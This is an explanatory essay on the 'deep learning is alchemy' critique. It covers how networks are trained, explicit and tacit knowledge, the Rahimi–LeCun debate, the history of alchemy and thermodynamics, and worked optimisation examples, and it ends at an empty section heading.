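# Is deep learning alchemy? The critique of data-driven AI without explicit knowledge

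## How deep learning works and what explicit knowledge is

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence systems. A computer takes a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and changes those numbers little by little until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Engineers who build a translation program this way supply sentences and their translations, without writing any rules of grammar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and image generators are built with this method, and that their inner workings "remain poorly understood".

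People often confuse two complaints that critics have made about deep learning. One is about the people who build the systems. In a 2017 conference talk, two machine learning researchers said the field had become alchemy, because its methods worked and nobody could say why. The other complaint, which is older, is that a system trained only on data contains no explicit knowledge (no rules, causes or laws) and so understands nothing. Both complaints reflect a practical worry about whether anyone can rely on a learned system when new data differ from its training data.

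### A network and its training

The building block of deep learning is the artificial neuron. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, the activation function. The result is σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b), where σ is the activation function. A common choice for σ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A network arranges neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer serve as inputs to the next, and "deep" means only that there are many layers. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and their values determine which function the network computes, such as one that takes in pixels and returns the name of an object.

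A school pupil could do this arithmetic, but the quantity of it makes the network hard to understand. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the present boom had 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights. According to *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), the final state of such a network does not reduce to any simple formula that a person could understand.

The loss measures how wrong the network is. To calculate it, the computer compares the network's output with the right answer for each training example, for instance by squaring the difference, and averages the results over all the examples. Training is a search for parameters that make this average small.

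A simple example shows how the search works. Someone drops a stone from 5 metres, times the fall at 1.01 seconds, and wants a function of the form t = w × h, which gives the time t from the height h with a single parameter, w. The search starts at w = 0.1. The function then gives 0.5 s, which is 0.51 s too little, so the loss, the square of this error, is about 0.26. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at this point as −5.1, so the loss falls as w rises. Gradient descent moves w against the slope, by the slope times a chosen step size. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 0.151, the function gives 0.755 s, and the loss drops to 0.065. Each further step halves the remaining error.

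With 60 million parameters, the computer does the same thing in 60 million directions at once. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) uses the usual picture of a walker on a landscape whose height is the loss, always stepping in the direction of steepest descent. Because the full training set is usually too large to process at every step, the computer estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that when the computer uses the whole set, small enough steps are guaranteed to lower the training loss, but there is no general guarantee that the walk ends at the lowest point. Petersen and Zech point out that the landscape of a deep network is not a simple bowl, and that descent may get stuck in a dip well above the best solution. In practice the result is often good anyway, and mathematicians have had to work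 hard to explain why.

The choice of step size mattered in the toy case. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.61 and the predicted time to 3.05 s, and the error quadruples at every step after that. With a step size of 0.0001, the error takes about 140 steps to halve. The step size, or learning rate, is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training and that gradient descent does not change. Other hyperparameters include the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer and the batch size, but *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists* (2022) counts the learning rate among the most important. In the toy case, we can calculate by hand that the ideal value is 0.02, which reaches the answer in one step. Such a calculation is rarely possible for real networks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes practitioners as often relying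 on extensive search, manual tuning and expert intuition.

### Training data, test data and one distribution

A low training loss does not by itself show that a model will do well on new examples. *Generalization*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares two students who prepare for an exam with past papers. One memorises every answer, which earns full marks if the examiners reuse old questions but may be useless if they do not. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and scores 90% on both old and new questions. Generalisation means performing well on examples not used in training, while overfitting means fitting the training examples more closely than the pattern behind them.

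To tell the two apart, engineers hold back some of the data as a test set. An engineer who tries fifty step sizes and keeps the one with the best test score has indirectly trained on the test set. To avoid this, engineers usually hold back a further portion, the validation set, for choosing hyperparameters, and ideally use the test set only at the end. The 2012 ImageNet contest had roughly 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 150,000 test images. According to the textbook, practice is often sloppier. Researchers reuse the same test sets for years, and the line between validation and test data becomes "worryingly ambiguous".

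Held-out data are unusually important in deep learning. A large network can fit even arbitrary labels, so success on the training set is not evidence that it has learned a pattern. Someone has to test the network afterwards on examples it has not seen.

The standard theory assumes that all training and test examples are independent draws from a single source, the training distribution. If later data also come from that source, a clean test score estimates future performance much as an opinion poll estimates an election result. If they don't, according to Dive into Deep Learning, the score supports no conclusion about the new data without some other assumption about how the two sources relate. A classifier trained on daylight photographs and then used at night has undergone a distribution shift, and the night photographs are out of distribution for it. Its score on held-out daylight photographs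 is accurate for daylight but of little help in predicting how well it will work at night.

### Explicit knowledge

A data-driven system gets its behaviour mainly from fitting examples. In an older tradition of AI, researchers wrote knowledge into the system by hand, as statements that a person can read, check and reason with. Explicit knowledge here means such statements, including rules, equations and causal diagrams.

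Hand-written code is not automatically explicit knowledge, however. Brachman and Levesque (2005) make the point with two tiny programs that name the colours of things. The first is a list of commands: for snow, print "It's white"; for grass, print "It's green". The second has one general command to look up a colour and, kept apart from it, a stock of statements: snow is white, vegetation is green, grass consists of vegetation, and a thing has the colour of whatever it consists of. The two programs give the same answers, but only the second has a knowledge base. Add the single statement that lettuce consists of vegetation, and the second program will call lettuce green. (Both programs also give the colour of the sky as yellow. Explicit knowledge can be false; its merit is that a reader can spot the falsehood.)

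Course slides from UNSW in Sydney reproduce two conditions that the computer scientist Brian Smith set out for structures of this kind. Outside observers must naturally take the structures to be statements of what the system knows, and the structures must help cause the system's behaviour, however anyone interprets them. A comment in a program meets only the first condition, because the computer skips it. The weights of a neural network plainly meet the second. They don't meet the first, because someone who printed out 60 million weights would not naturally read them as statements of what the network knows about cats.

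Much human skill is like this too. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle remarked that a witty person makes good jokes without being able to give the recipe. In the 1970s, AI researchers interviewed experts to turn their skill into rules, and found that the experts very often could not say what rules they followed. This kind of competence is tacit knowledge. *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, which discusses both examples, says that deep networks have "knowledge how" but largely lack "knowledge with a rationale", meaning knowledge that a theory or a causal account explains and supports.

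### The falling stone

In a second measurement, the stone takes 2.02 s to fall 20 m. A single neuron with no activation function would learn the straight line through the two points, t = 0.673 + 0.0673h. Its training loss is zero because the line passes through both points.

| Height | Straight line | Law of free fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m (training) | 1.01 s | 1.01 s |
| 10 m | 1.35 s | 1.43 s |
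| 20 m (training) | 2.02 s | 2.02 s |
| 100 m | 7.4 s | 4.5 s |

The right-hand column comes from t = √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For a heavy stone these are very nearly the real times. The fitted line is slightly wrong between its two training points and badly wrong at 100 m. The law can also be adapted to other places because g has a physical meaning. Using the Moon's value, 1.62, gives 2.5 s for a 5 m drop there, without a new measurement. The fitted line can't be adapted this way because neither of its numbers stands for gravity.

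The error at 10 m comes from using only two points and a straight line. A ReLU network trained on thousands of measurements between 5 and 20 m could follow the curve there very closely. But those measurements would not determine its prediction at 100 m. Petersen and Zech prove that ReLU networks are exactly the continuous functions with finitely many straight pieces. Far enough beyond the data, the network's curve must therefore be a straight line, and measurements below 20 m do not determine which line. If it continued from 20 m with the true curve's slope there, the network would predict 6.1 s at 100 m.

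But the error came from the assumed shape of the curve, not from fitting itself. Someone who fitted t = a√h to the original two points would find a ≈ 0.45 and predict t correctly at 100 m. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and here it determines the predictions outside the measured range.

The law also has a limited range because it leaves out air resistance. Physics Van's *Real vs. Ideal Stones*, a University of Illinois answer page, recommends timing a falling rock to measure a cliff provided that the cliff is not too high, the wind is light and the rock is big. Nave's *Terminal Velocity* gives 32 metres per second as the greatest speed a golf ball reaches in a fall through air, but the simple law predicts that it would land at 44 after a 100 m drop. If air resistance grows with the square of the speed, as is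 usually assumed, the fall takes about 5.3 s, not the 4.5 s the law predicts. From very great heights, the ball spends nearly all its time at top speed, and the time of fall approaches the height divided by that speed, as HyperPhysics' *Freefall From Specified Height* explains. This is again a straight-line relation, but with less than half the slope of the fitted one. Unlike the line-fitter, the physicist can use the ball's weight and size to work out roughly where the simple law will fail before dropping anything.

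### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls deep learning alchemy may mean that its makers do not know why their methods work, that the trained system contains no explicit knowledge of its subject, or that nobody can rely on the system beyond its training data. These are three different claims. Fairly ordinary cases show that none of them entails another, so neither of the first two proves the last.

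A system can be reliable and contain explicit knowledge even if its makers don't understand why it works. People bred animals for desirable traits long before anyone had heard of genes, and in *The Origin of Species* Darwin described the principle of selection as "anciently followed". A breeder who knows no genetics can own a flock that breeds true and does well on pasture where none of its ancestors grazed. Similarly, a clerk who copies the law of free fall from a textbook into a spreadsheet has built a system that contains the law, even if the clerk has no idea why the formula includes a square root.

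The medical program MYCIN, from the 1970s, is the opposite case. It advised doctors on bacterial infections using readable rules that each paired a pattern with an action. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that within its intended use it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. Yet if a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. The program could not represent illness or death. McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. MYCIN had no training data, but the cases its designers foresaw played a comparable role. Outside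 those cases, neither the explicit rules nor the designers' understanding of the program prevented dangerous advice.

We also can't conclude from a system's lack of explicit knowledge that nobody understands it or that it will fail in new conditions. The straight line through the two drop times contains no physics, but whoever fitted it can understand completely how it arose and why it fails at 100 m. A cyclist who can't explain how she keeps her balance can still ride a borrowed bicycle over cobbles she has never seen.

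The claims may still bear on one another as evidence. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* takes an example from Leibniz. The Greeks and Romans had always seen day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to expect this everywhere, because the rule fails on the Arctic islands of Nova Zembla. More observations from Athens and Rome would have confirmed the rule. Astronomy explains why it holds at those latitudes, and the same explanation shows that it must fail near the poles. Without such a theory, someone has to go to the Arctic and look, just as the breeder learns about a new pasture by putting sheep on it.

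## The charge of alchemy and the first replies

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a test-of-time prize at NIPS, then the leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, which the two had prepared together, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had used the same word against AI in the 1960s, but Rahimi and Recht were machine learning researchers themselves. The speech was published as *Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks*, dated 5 December 2017, according to the online reading list *Random Feature Methods in Machine Learning*.

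### The speech

The winning paper was about kernel methods, which make a prediction by comparing a new example x with every training example. The prediction is f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + α_N·k(x, x_N), where k measures how similar two examples are and training sets the weights α. With a million training examples, the sum has a million terms, and the usual way of training requires comparing about half a trillion pairs. To avoid this, Rahimi and Recht drew D simple wave-like functions z₁, …, z_D at random, without looking at the data, and showed that the similarity k(x, x′) is close to the average of the products z_j(x)·z_j(x′). Substituting that average into the formula for f and collecting terms gives f(x) = w₁z₁(x) + … + w_D·z_D(x), which has only D weights to fit, however many training examples there are.

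The error of such an average shrinks with the square root of D, so an approximation ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many random functions. Rahimi recalled in the speech that the method had needed far fewer functions in practice than this theory called for, so a close imitation of k could not be what made it work. He and Recht then looked for another explanation. In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), they analysed the method as a shallow network with a middle layer of arbitrary random functions, and derived a limit on its test error from the number of functions and the size of the dataset.

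Rahimi said that fear of the "rigor police", colleagues who might stop at their poster and ask awkward questions, had kept them honest. The phrase was poorly received, and within days Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they had meant an inner voice that asks whether an explanation gets to the bottom of a problem or only supplies an intuition.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) quotes the passage of the speech in which Rahimi credited alchemists with metallurgy, medicines, textile dyes and modern glass-making. But alchemists had also believed that they could make gold and that leeches cured diseases, Rahimi added, and most of their theories had to be abandoned to make way for modern physics and chemistry. "If you're building photo sharing services, alchemy is fine," Rahimi said. But engineers were now building systems that govern health care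 and civil debate, and Rahimi wanted those to rest on "rigorous, reliable, verifiable knowledge".

### The argument

Rahimi and Recht did not lay their case out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. Practice in machine learning has outrun explanation.
2. Researchers build knowledge that others can use from simple experiments and simple theorems.
3. Without such knowledge, methods fail in ways that nobody can diagnose.
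4. Systems with high stakes need a better foundation than photo sharing does.

They concluded that researchers should put more effort into explaining their methods. In the addendum, they stated that they did not want less invention or a slower pace.

The best-known reply came from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He did not dispute that explanation lagged behind practice, and he agreed that the methods needed better understanding, but he objected to what he took as a demand that theory come first. He argued that in the history of technology the invention has almost always come before the theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. This happens, he said, because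 theorists left to themselves study simple things and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

LeCun thought the demand for theory was dangerous as well as unhistorical. In his account, it led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. The networks worked in many situations, but nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a good solution, so researchers moved to methods with proofs. His list of these methods includes "1957-style random feature methods", which seems aimed at the prize-winning paper. He compared such researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else.

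LeCun was on the losing side in those years, so he knows the events firsthand but is hardly neutral. Missing theory was probably not the only cause, since researchers in the 1990s also lacked the fast graphics processors and the huge collection of labelled photographs used by the 2012 ImageNet winner. Still, the episode is a good reason not to treat a missing proof as evidence that a method will fail.

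In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied that he and Recht were demanding theory, writing, "Math for math's sake won't help." He wrote that the problem was teaching. LeCun had probably run more experiments than almost anyone and had built up good intuitions, but newcomers saw only whole models that worked as if by magic, because researchers did not talk in terms of small building blocks. Rahimi wanted those who were good at alchemy to pass on what they knew through small experiments and theorems that others could follow. The addendum also puts better experiments ahead of more mathematics. It takes as its model the experimental physicist, who changes one thing at a time to explain a complicated system, and criticizes machine learning because experiment there had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked.

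So LeCun's historical point mostly doesn't apply to the speech as its authors explained it. It does count against the cruder view that nobody should use a method before theorists can explain it, which some of his audience may well have held.

The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), published on Windows on Theory. He conceded that LeCun was right in one sense, and pointed out that Jack Edmonds, in the paper that defined what theorists now call an efficient algorithm, had warned against letting a rigid criterion hold back practical algorithms that failed to meet it. But Barak argued that where to search depends on the goal. Someone who needs the keys tonight should search where they fell, while someone who wants to map the whole area can sensibly begin with the lit part and extend the light from there. On this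 view, a theorem about a toy network is a reasonable first step, even if nobody would ever use the network.

### Steam

LeCun ended his case by saying that Rahimi's complaint was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. Other writers have taken up the steam engine more than any of his other examples, so it is worth checking.

The dates support LeCun. Thomas Newcomen built the first piston-operated steam engine in 1712, and Watt improved it about fifty years later. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolas Léonard Sadi Carnot*, there had still been no real scientific study of steam engines when Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, began his book about them. It was published in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits the book with creating thermodynamics. Carnot also learned from the engineers directly.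 His surviving manuscripts include translations of two of Watt's papers, according to *Carnot Sadi*, a biographical essay.

When the theory came, it showed that there is a limit to how much work an engine can get from heat. Carnot set out to learn whether the power of heat had an upper limit and whether anything could do the job better than steam, according to *June 12, 1824* (2009), a short history from the American Physical Society. He imagined an ideal engine that takes in heat at a high temperature, gives some of it up at a low one, and can run equally well in reverse. No engine working between the same two temperatures can get more work from the same heat. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains that the ratio of work to heat in this ideal cycle depends only on the temperatures, so replacing steam with another substance can't raise the limit.

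In its later form, the rule is that an engine can turn at most 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C can therefore convert at most 1 − 303/373, or 19%. Raising the boiler to 200 °C raises the limit to 36%. A builder who had spent a lifetime improving engines by trial and error would not have known that there was a limit, or that hotter steam would raise it and a better valve would not. Rudolf Clausius later used Carnot's principle to define entropy, which physicists now apply to far more than engines.

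Steam therefore bears out LeCun's claim about the order of events. It doesn't show that engineers can get along without explanation in the meantime. Watt himself was no blind tinkerer. He experimented on a small model of Newcomen's engine and found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, because each stroke cooled it with cold water. He therefore condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. That was a simple experiment which isolated one cause and which anyone could follow, much the kind of thing Rahimi was asking for, and it came decades before Carnot. (Two of LeCun's other examples are weaker. Radio did precede information theory, but Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves some twenty years before anyone produced them on purpose, and Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.)

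LeCun repeated his view in 2023, and VentureBeat asked Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist who had called AI alchemy, to respond. Gilbert objected that engineering like that of the steam engine was historically built on natural science, so engineers understood the underlying mechanisms. That is wrong, or at least far too strong, for early steam engines. His other objection is stronger. The theory behind dams covers both large and small ones, he argued, whereas today's language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". If he is right, simple experiments on small networks may teach researchers little about large ones, which is a problem for Rahimi's programme as much as for LeCun's.

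### When "it works" is the only evidence

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, thought that LeCun had argued against points Rahimi never made. In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), Huszár accepted the use of methods that nobody could yet justify, but he did not accept testing them loosely. He reported that getting a new deep learning idea to work is a fragile process, which bears on the third step of the argument, about failures that nobody can diagnose. Nothing works for a long time, then something does, and it is often unclear which change made the difference. Researchers run many variants and publish the one with the best results.

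Suppose a researcher tries twenty variants of a method, none of them better than the old one, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking better on the test. The probability that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the winning variant can't know about the other nineteen. So the strength of the evidence that a method works, which LeCun took more or less as given, depends on how carefully researchers have tested it.

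Huszár had also met resistance when he found a theoretical flaw in a training method called scheduled sampling. People answered that the method had won a benchmark competition and so must be correct. He thought it was a problem if a method worked for reasons other than those its inventors gave. Rahimi and Recht's own work is a mild example. Their first account of random features did not explain their results, which they discovered by asking why so few functions were enough.

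Huszár traced part of the trouble to incentives. He pictured the field's knowledge as a graph, with methods as points and connections between them as lines. Researchers can add a new point, find a line between two existing points, or fill in an obvious gap. The field celebrates new points, and pressure to publish pushes people towards filling gaps. Finding lines, the source of explanation, brings too little reward. LeCun had complained that reviewers once dismissed neural networks for lacking guarantees. Huszár thought reviewers now made a similar mistake by dismissing ideas that did not beat the best existing score. He thought the first paper on generative adversarial networks, an influential way of producing images, would have been unpublishable by 2017 because its pictures were not pretty enough.

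The third step was open to dispute, however, because some failures that look like alchemy have ordinary causes. According to the addendum, a colleague traced one of the speech's own examples of mysterious failure to a software bug.

### What alchemists did

Both sides used "alchemy" to mean successful practice without understanding. Historians of alchemy describe something rather different.

In the seventeenth century, "alchemy" and "chymistry" meant largely the same thing. *The Problem of Alchemy* (Newman, 2015) describes a field that covered pigments, acids, distilled spirits, ore testing, medicines and attempts to turn base metals into gold. *Alchemy vs. chemistry* (1998), by William Newman and Lawrence Principe, found that writers did not generally restrict "alchemy" to gold-making until the end of that century, if even then. Isaac Newton copied out and composed about a million words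 on alchemy, and his laboratory notebooks record some thirty years of alchemical experiments, though Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), a trade-press account of the quarrel, credits him with introducing the science that replaced it.

Alchemical work was also more than trial and error. George Starkey, who taught the chemist Robert Boyle, kept laboratory notebooks in the 1650s. American Scientist's 2003 review of Newman and Principe's book on the notebooks describes a familiar routine in which Starkey read the literature, made a conjecture, tested it and drew a conclusion. He also tested processes that he believed God had revealed to him, and they did not always work. Starkey had learned from the books of the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont, who held that weight is always conserved. Newman and Principe suggest that the practice of weighing everything before and after a reaction passed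 from van Helmont through Starkey and the Paris chemist Wilhelm Homberg to Antoine Lavoisier, who usually gets the credit for it.

Alchemists also had a theory, in which metals were compounds of mercury and sulphur in varying amounts. Miners often found silver in lead ore and gold in silver ore, so it was reasonable to conclude that base metals slowly ripened into noble ones underground. *Gold, Secrecy, and Prestige*, a review of Principe's *The Secrets of Alchemy* in Distillations, describes the alchemist as copying nature. *One Book Opens Another* (Dickey, 2012) quotes Principe, who insists that alchemy was "more than a collection of recipes" and needed a body of theory to guide it.

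This spoils the comparison in its simplest form. The gold-makers had an explanation, but it was false. Their case is closer to Huszár's complaint, that methods work for reasons other than those their inventors gave, than to the complaint that there is no explanation at all. The comparison is also unfair to deep learning in one respect, since neural networks do recognise objects and translate sentences, while nobody ever made gold from lead in a furnace. Rahimi's examples of glass and dyes are a better parallel because those methods worked.

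The speech's example of leeches is even weaker. Around 1643 van Helmont challenged orthodox physicians to a contest over bloodletting. James Lind Library's *Van Helmont JB (1648)* gives the terms in translation. The two sides would take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and similar illnesses and divide them by casting lots. The physicians would treat their half as they saw fit, and van Helmont would treat the other half without bloodletting or noticeable purging. Each side would stake 300 florins, and they would compare the number of funerals. According to *van Helmont's proposal for a randomised comparison of treating fevers*, historians have regarded this as the first proposal to use random allocation in a clinical trial. James Lind Library's *George Starkey's 1658 challenge to Galenists to compare their treatment results* reports that Starkey issued a similar challenge, with time limits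 for the cures but without casting lots.

Van Helmont's contest also suggests a reply to the last step of Rahimi's argument, which LeCun did not address. Counting funerals doesn't require a correct theory of fever. A hospital could likewise test a diagnostic network on patients without knowing why it works, just as doctors prescribe some drugs whose action they can't explain. But a trial, like a test score, is a poor guide to cases unlike those it covered, where an explanation of how the network works could help.

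The split between chemistry and alchemy also happened differently from the usual story. Chemists dropped gold-making rather suddenly in the 1720s, and Principe (2015), in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, finds no evidence that a new theory or experiment had refuted it. The theoretical arguments against it had changed little since the thirteenth century. If anything, the new mechanical philosophy made it more plausible, since substances all made of the same matter might turn into one another. Principe thinks chemists at the Paris Academy of Sciences dropped it because they needed to become respectable. Gold-making was associated with fraud, and the Academy's secretary, Bernard de Fontenelle, used *alchimiste* as a term of ridicule for people he wanted to exclude. In 1722 the Academy's chemist Étienne-François Geoffroy read a paper in public on the tricks of false gold-makers, most of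 it copied from a book that an alchemist had published in 1617. Newman adds that leading chemists of the period kept using the same apparatus and largely the same theories of matter as their alchemical predecessors.

So "alchemy" became an insult partly through a campaign over status. Rahimi and Recht said they did not mean it as an insult, but LeCun, who had spent years defending neural networks as respectable science, understandably took it as one.

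The comparison does hold for how knowledge passes from one person to another. Starkey described his procedures clearly in his private notes, but in his publications he wrapped them in allegory and left out steps and ingredients. Other alchemists used cover names, so "Venus" might mean copper and "Vulcan" fire. A newcomer had to find a master or spend years deciphering books. Rahimi's newcomer to deep learning is in a similar position, though mostly for a different reason. Starkey knew what he had done and hid it, while many skilled builders of neural networks would gladly share what they know but can't put it into words. Trade secrecy has since made the likeness stronger. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not publish the model's size or training method.

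### Alchemy as a compliment

Some people have been happy to accept the label. The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf asked in 2021 whether it would be such a bad thing if AI were the new alchemy. In Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, he argued that knowledge can flow "uphill", from practical tinkering to fundamental ideas, as well as down from theory to application. His main example is steam power, which led to thermodynamics. Another is shipbuilding, in which people improved hulls by experience for millennia before nineteenth-century scientists developed equations for the motion of fluids. He counted alchemy as a useful and perhaps necessary forerunner of chemistry. But he also called it a "hyper-science" that promised too much, and saw the same danger in people's confidence in algorithms. His examples are all success stories, though. Tinkering also led people to try to make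 gold, which failed, and someone in the middle of it can't easily tell whether it will succeed.

In a May 2023 talk reported by VentureBeat, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, also suggested that training a neural network is perhaps a kind of alchemy, or like refining a crude material, the data. Asked how ChatGPT could surprise the people who had built it, Sutskever answered that they had built only "a process which builds the thing", and that one could study the mysterious result for years. Rahimi was worried that researchers could not explain why their training methods work, whereas Sutskever was describing a trained network that its makers cannot explain. They might well be unable to explain it even if they understood the training perfectly.

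### What the outputs mean

Cappelen and Dever, two philosophers of language, side with Rahimi against LeCun. They also charge that the makers of AI systems present the outputs as meaningful but have no theory of why the outputs mean what we take them to mean.

In their example, a woman called Lucie applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't help her understand. The bank then explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, each with the score that a human assessor had given. With other training data, the same starting network might have learned to predict people's favourite films.

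The book gives the opposing case to Alfred, an imaginary engineer who thinks philosophers should go away. Alfred considers it loose talk to say that a program "says" something. He argues that the number is the result of a long calculation, and that the bank should heed it because the software is reliable. If anyone is speaking, he thinks, it is the programmer who labelled the output. The philosopher in the dialogue then brings up SkinVision, a program that assesses moles from photographs. He asks whether it would become legal software if a perverse programmer made it print "guilty of second degree murder" wherever it now prints a high chance of malignancy. Alfred replies that of course it wouldn't, because its whole training history made it a detector of diseased moles. His answer concedes that the label doesn't determine what the output is about, and begins to offer a theory of what does.

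Cappelen and Dever develop a theory of roughly this kind, in which an output's meaning depends largely on the system's history and surroundings, not on its inner workings alone. They point out that the same is true of people, who mean things even though looking inside a skull reveals only neurons and electrical impulses. They also argue that a sceptic who holds that SmartCredit's outputs have no meaning is making a substantive claim too, and must explain what meaning is and why the program lacks it.

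This charge also accuses the makers of ignorance, but about a different subject from Rahimi's. A complete theory of why gradient descent works would not answer Lucie's question. Alfred can still say that none of this matters to a bank that has checked its software, and for many purposes he may be right. But calling the software reliable implies that it gets something right, and in Lucie's case it isn't obvious what. The number 550 might stand for her chance of failing to repay, or for the score that one of the old assessors would have given her. These differ only for applicants whom the assessors misjudged, and a test against the assessors' scores would count the network as correct each time it repeated their mistake.

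## Methods that worked before anyone could explain them

In the speech, Rahimi supported the charge of alchemy with examples of methods that behave in puzzling ways. Two of them, gradient descent and batch normalisation, were already standard in deep learning, and researchers have since studied both closely. Other researchers have re-examined published claims of progress and found that some of the gains came from better tuning.

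### Gradient descent on a problem with a known answer

Rahimi tried gradient descent on a problem whose best solution is known. A fixed table of numbers, the matrix A, turns each input x (a list of numbers) into an output Ax. A network with two layers and no activation functions computes W₁W₂x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of adjustable weights. The goal of training is to make W₁W₂ equal A. Weights that do this exist, so the lowest possible loss is zero.

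Rahimi and Recht later published their code as a notebook, *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum in a Two Layer Linear Net*. The network in it has only 96 weights. They ran gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant, for 3,000 steps at each of four step sizes. The loss fell by a few orders of magnitude but did not reach zero. The curves looked similar when Rahimi and Recht minimised the exact average loss instead of an estimate from samples, so more data would not have helped.

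A problem with two adjustable numbers behaves in much the same way, and we can work it by hand. Let the loss be ½(x² + 0.0001y²), which is zero at x = y = 0. We start at x = y = 1 with a step size of 1. The slope is x in one direction and 0.0001y in the other, so the first step moves x from 1 to 0 and y from 1 to 0.9999. This cuts the loss by 99.99%, from 0.50005 to 0.00005. Each later step multiplies y by 0.9999, so y takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Anyone watching a graph of the loss would think training had finished, although y has hardly moved.

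A larger step size would speed up y, but x sets a limit. On the curve ½ax², the slope at x is ax, so a step of size η changes x to (1 − ηa)x. The number a is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. If ηa is greater than 2, the multiplier is below −1, and x jumps back and forth across the bottom of the curve, landing further away each time. The step size must therefore stay below 2 divided by the curvature. (In the falling-stone example the curvature was 50 and the limit 0.04, which is why a step size of 0.1 made the error grow.)

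Here the curvature is 1 along x and 0.0001 along y. At a step size of 1.9, just under the limit for x, y takes about 3,600 steps to halve. At 2.1, x grows in magnitude by 10% per step, which is more than 13,000-fold over a hundred steps. A step size of 10,000 would bring y to zero in one step but would multiply x by −9,999.

Measuring y in different units removes the difficulty. If y = 100u, the loss becomes ½(x² + u²), and one step of size 1 solves the problem exactly. The notebook recommends an older method, Levenberg–Marquardt, which in effect finds suitable units at every step by solving for all the weights together. This is easy with 96 weights, but with 60 million, a table with a row and a column for each weight would have 3.6 quadrillion entries. Adam is a compromise that needs less computation. It divides a running average of each weight's slope by the typical size of that slope,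 so its first step here would move x and y equally far.

Whether the unfinished part matters depends on the data. Suppose y is the error in the weight on an input that is typically about 0.01 in the training data. The loss scales the squared error by the square of the input, about 0.0001, so the error hardly affects the loss. If the same input is typically about 1 in later data, the leftover error raises the loss to 0.5, roughly its value before training.

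In the talk, Rahimi gave A a condition number of 10²⁰, which means that A stretches some inputs 10²⁰ times as much as others. A colleague remarked that this seemed high, and it is too high for double precision, the usual number format, which keeps about 16 significant digits. If the two-number problem had 10⁻²⁰ in place of 0.0001, the computer would round 1 − 10⁻²⁰ to 1, and y would never move. Computer arithmetic would cause that failure, so it would be a poor argument against gradient descent. Rahimi and Recht replied in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that a condition number of 10⁵ gives similar behaviour, and the notebook states that value.

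The notebook's code makes even 10⁵ doubtful. It fills the ten rows of A with random numbers, then multiplies the rows by ten evenly spaced factors, from 1 up to the stated condition number. The largest nine factors are within a factor of nine of one another, and nine rows are more than enough to determine how a matrix with six columns stretches its inputs. The real condition number will therefore usually be in the tens, however large the stated one is. If Rahimi built the matrix for the talk in the same way, the label of 10²⁰ was wrong, but the example was fairer than it looked, because gradient descent had trouble with a fairly mild problem.

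The example is still weak evidence that researchers don't know why their methods work. Slow progress on badly conditioned problems is a standard textbook topic, and after 3,000 steps a slow method looks much like a stuck one. The example better supports Rahimi's complaint about teaching, because a newcomer who judged training only by the loss curve would misread it.

According to the addendum, practitioners adjust their networks until gradient descent or Adam can fit them, so a method that lowers the training loss faster can do worse on test data. If that is right, gradient descent succeeds on real networks partly because people have kept the networks it suits, and nobody could explain its success by studying gradient descent alone.

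### Batch normalisation

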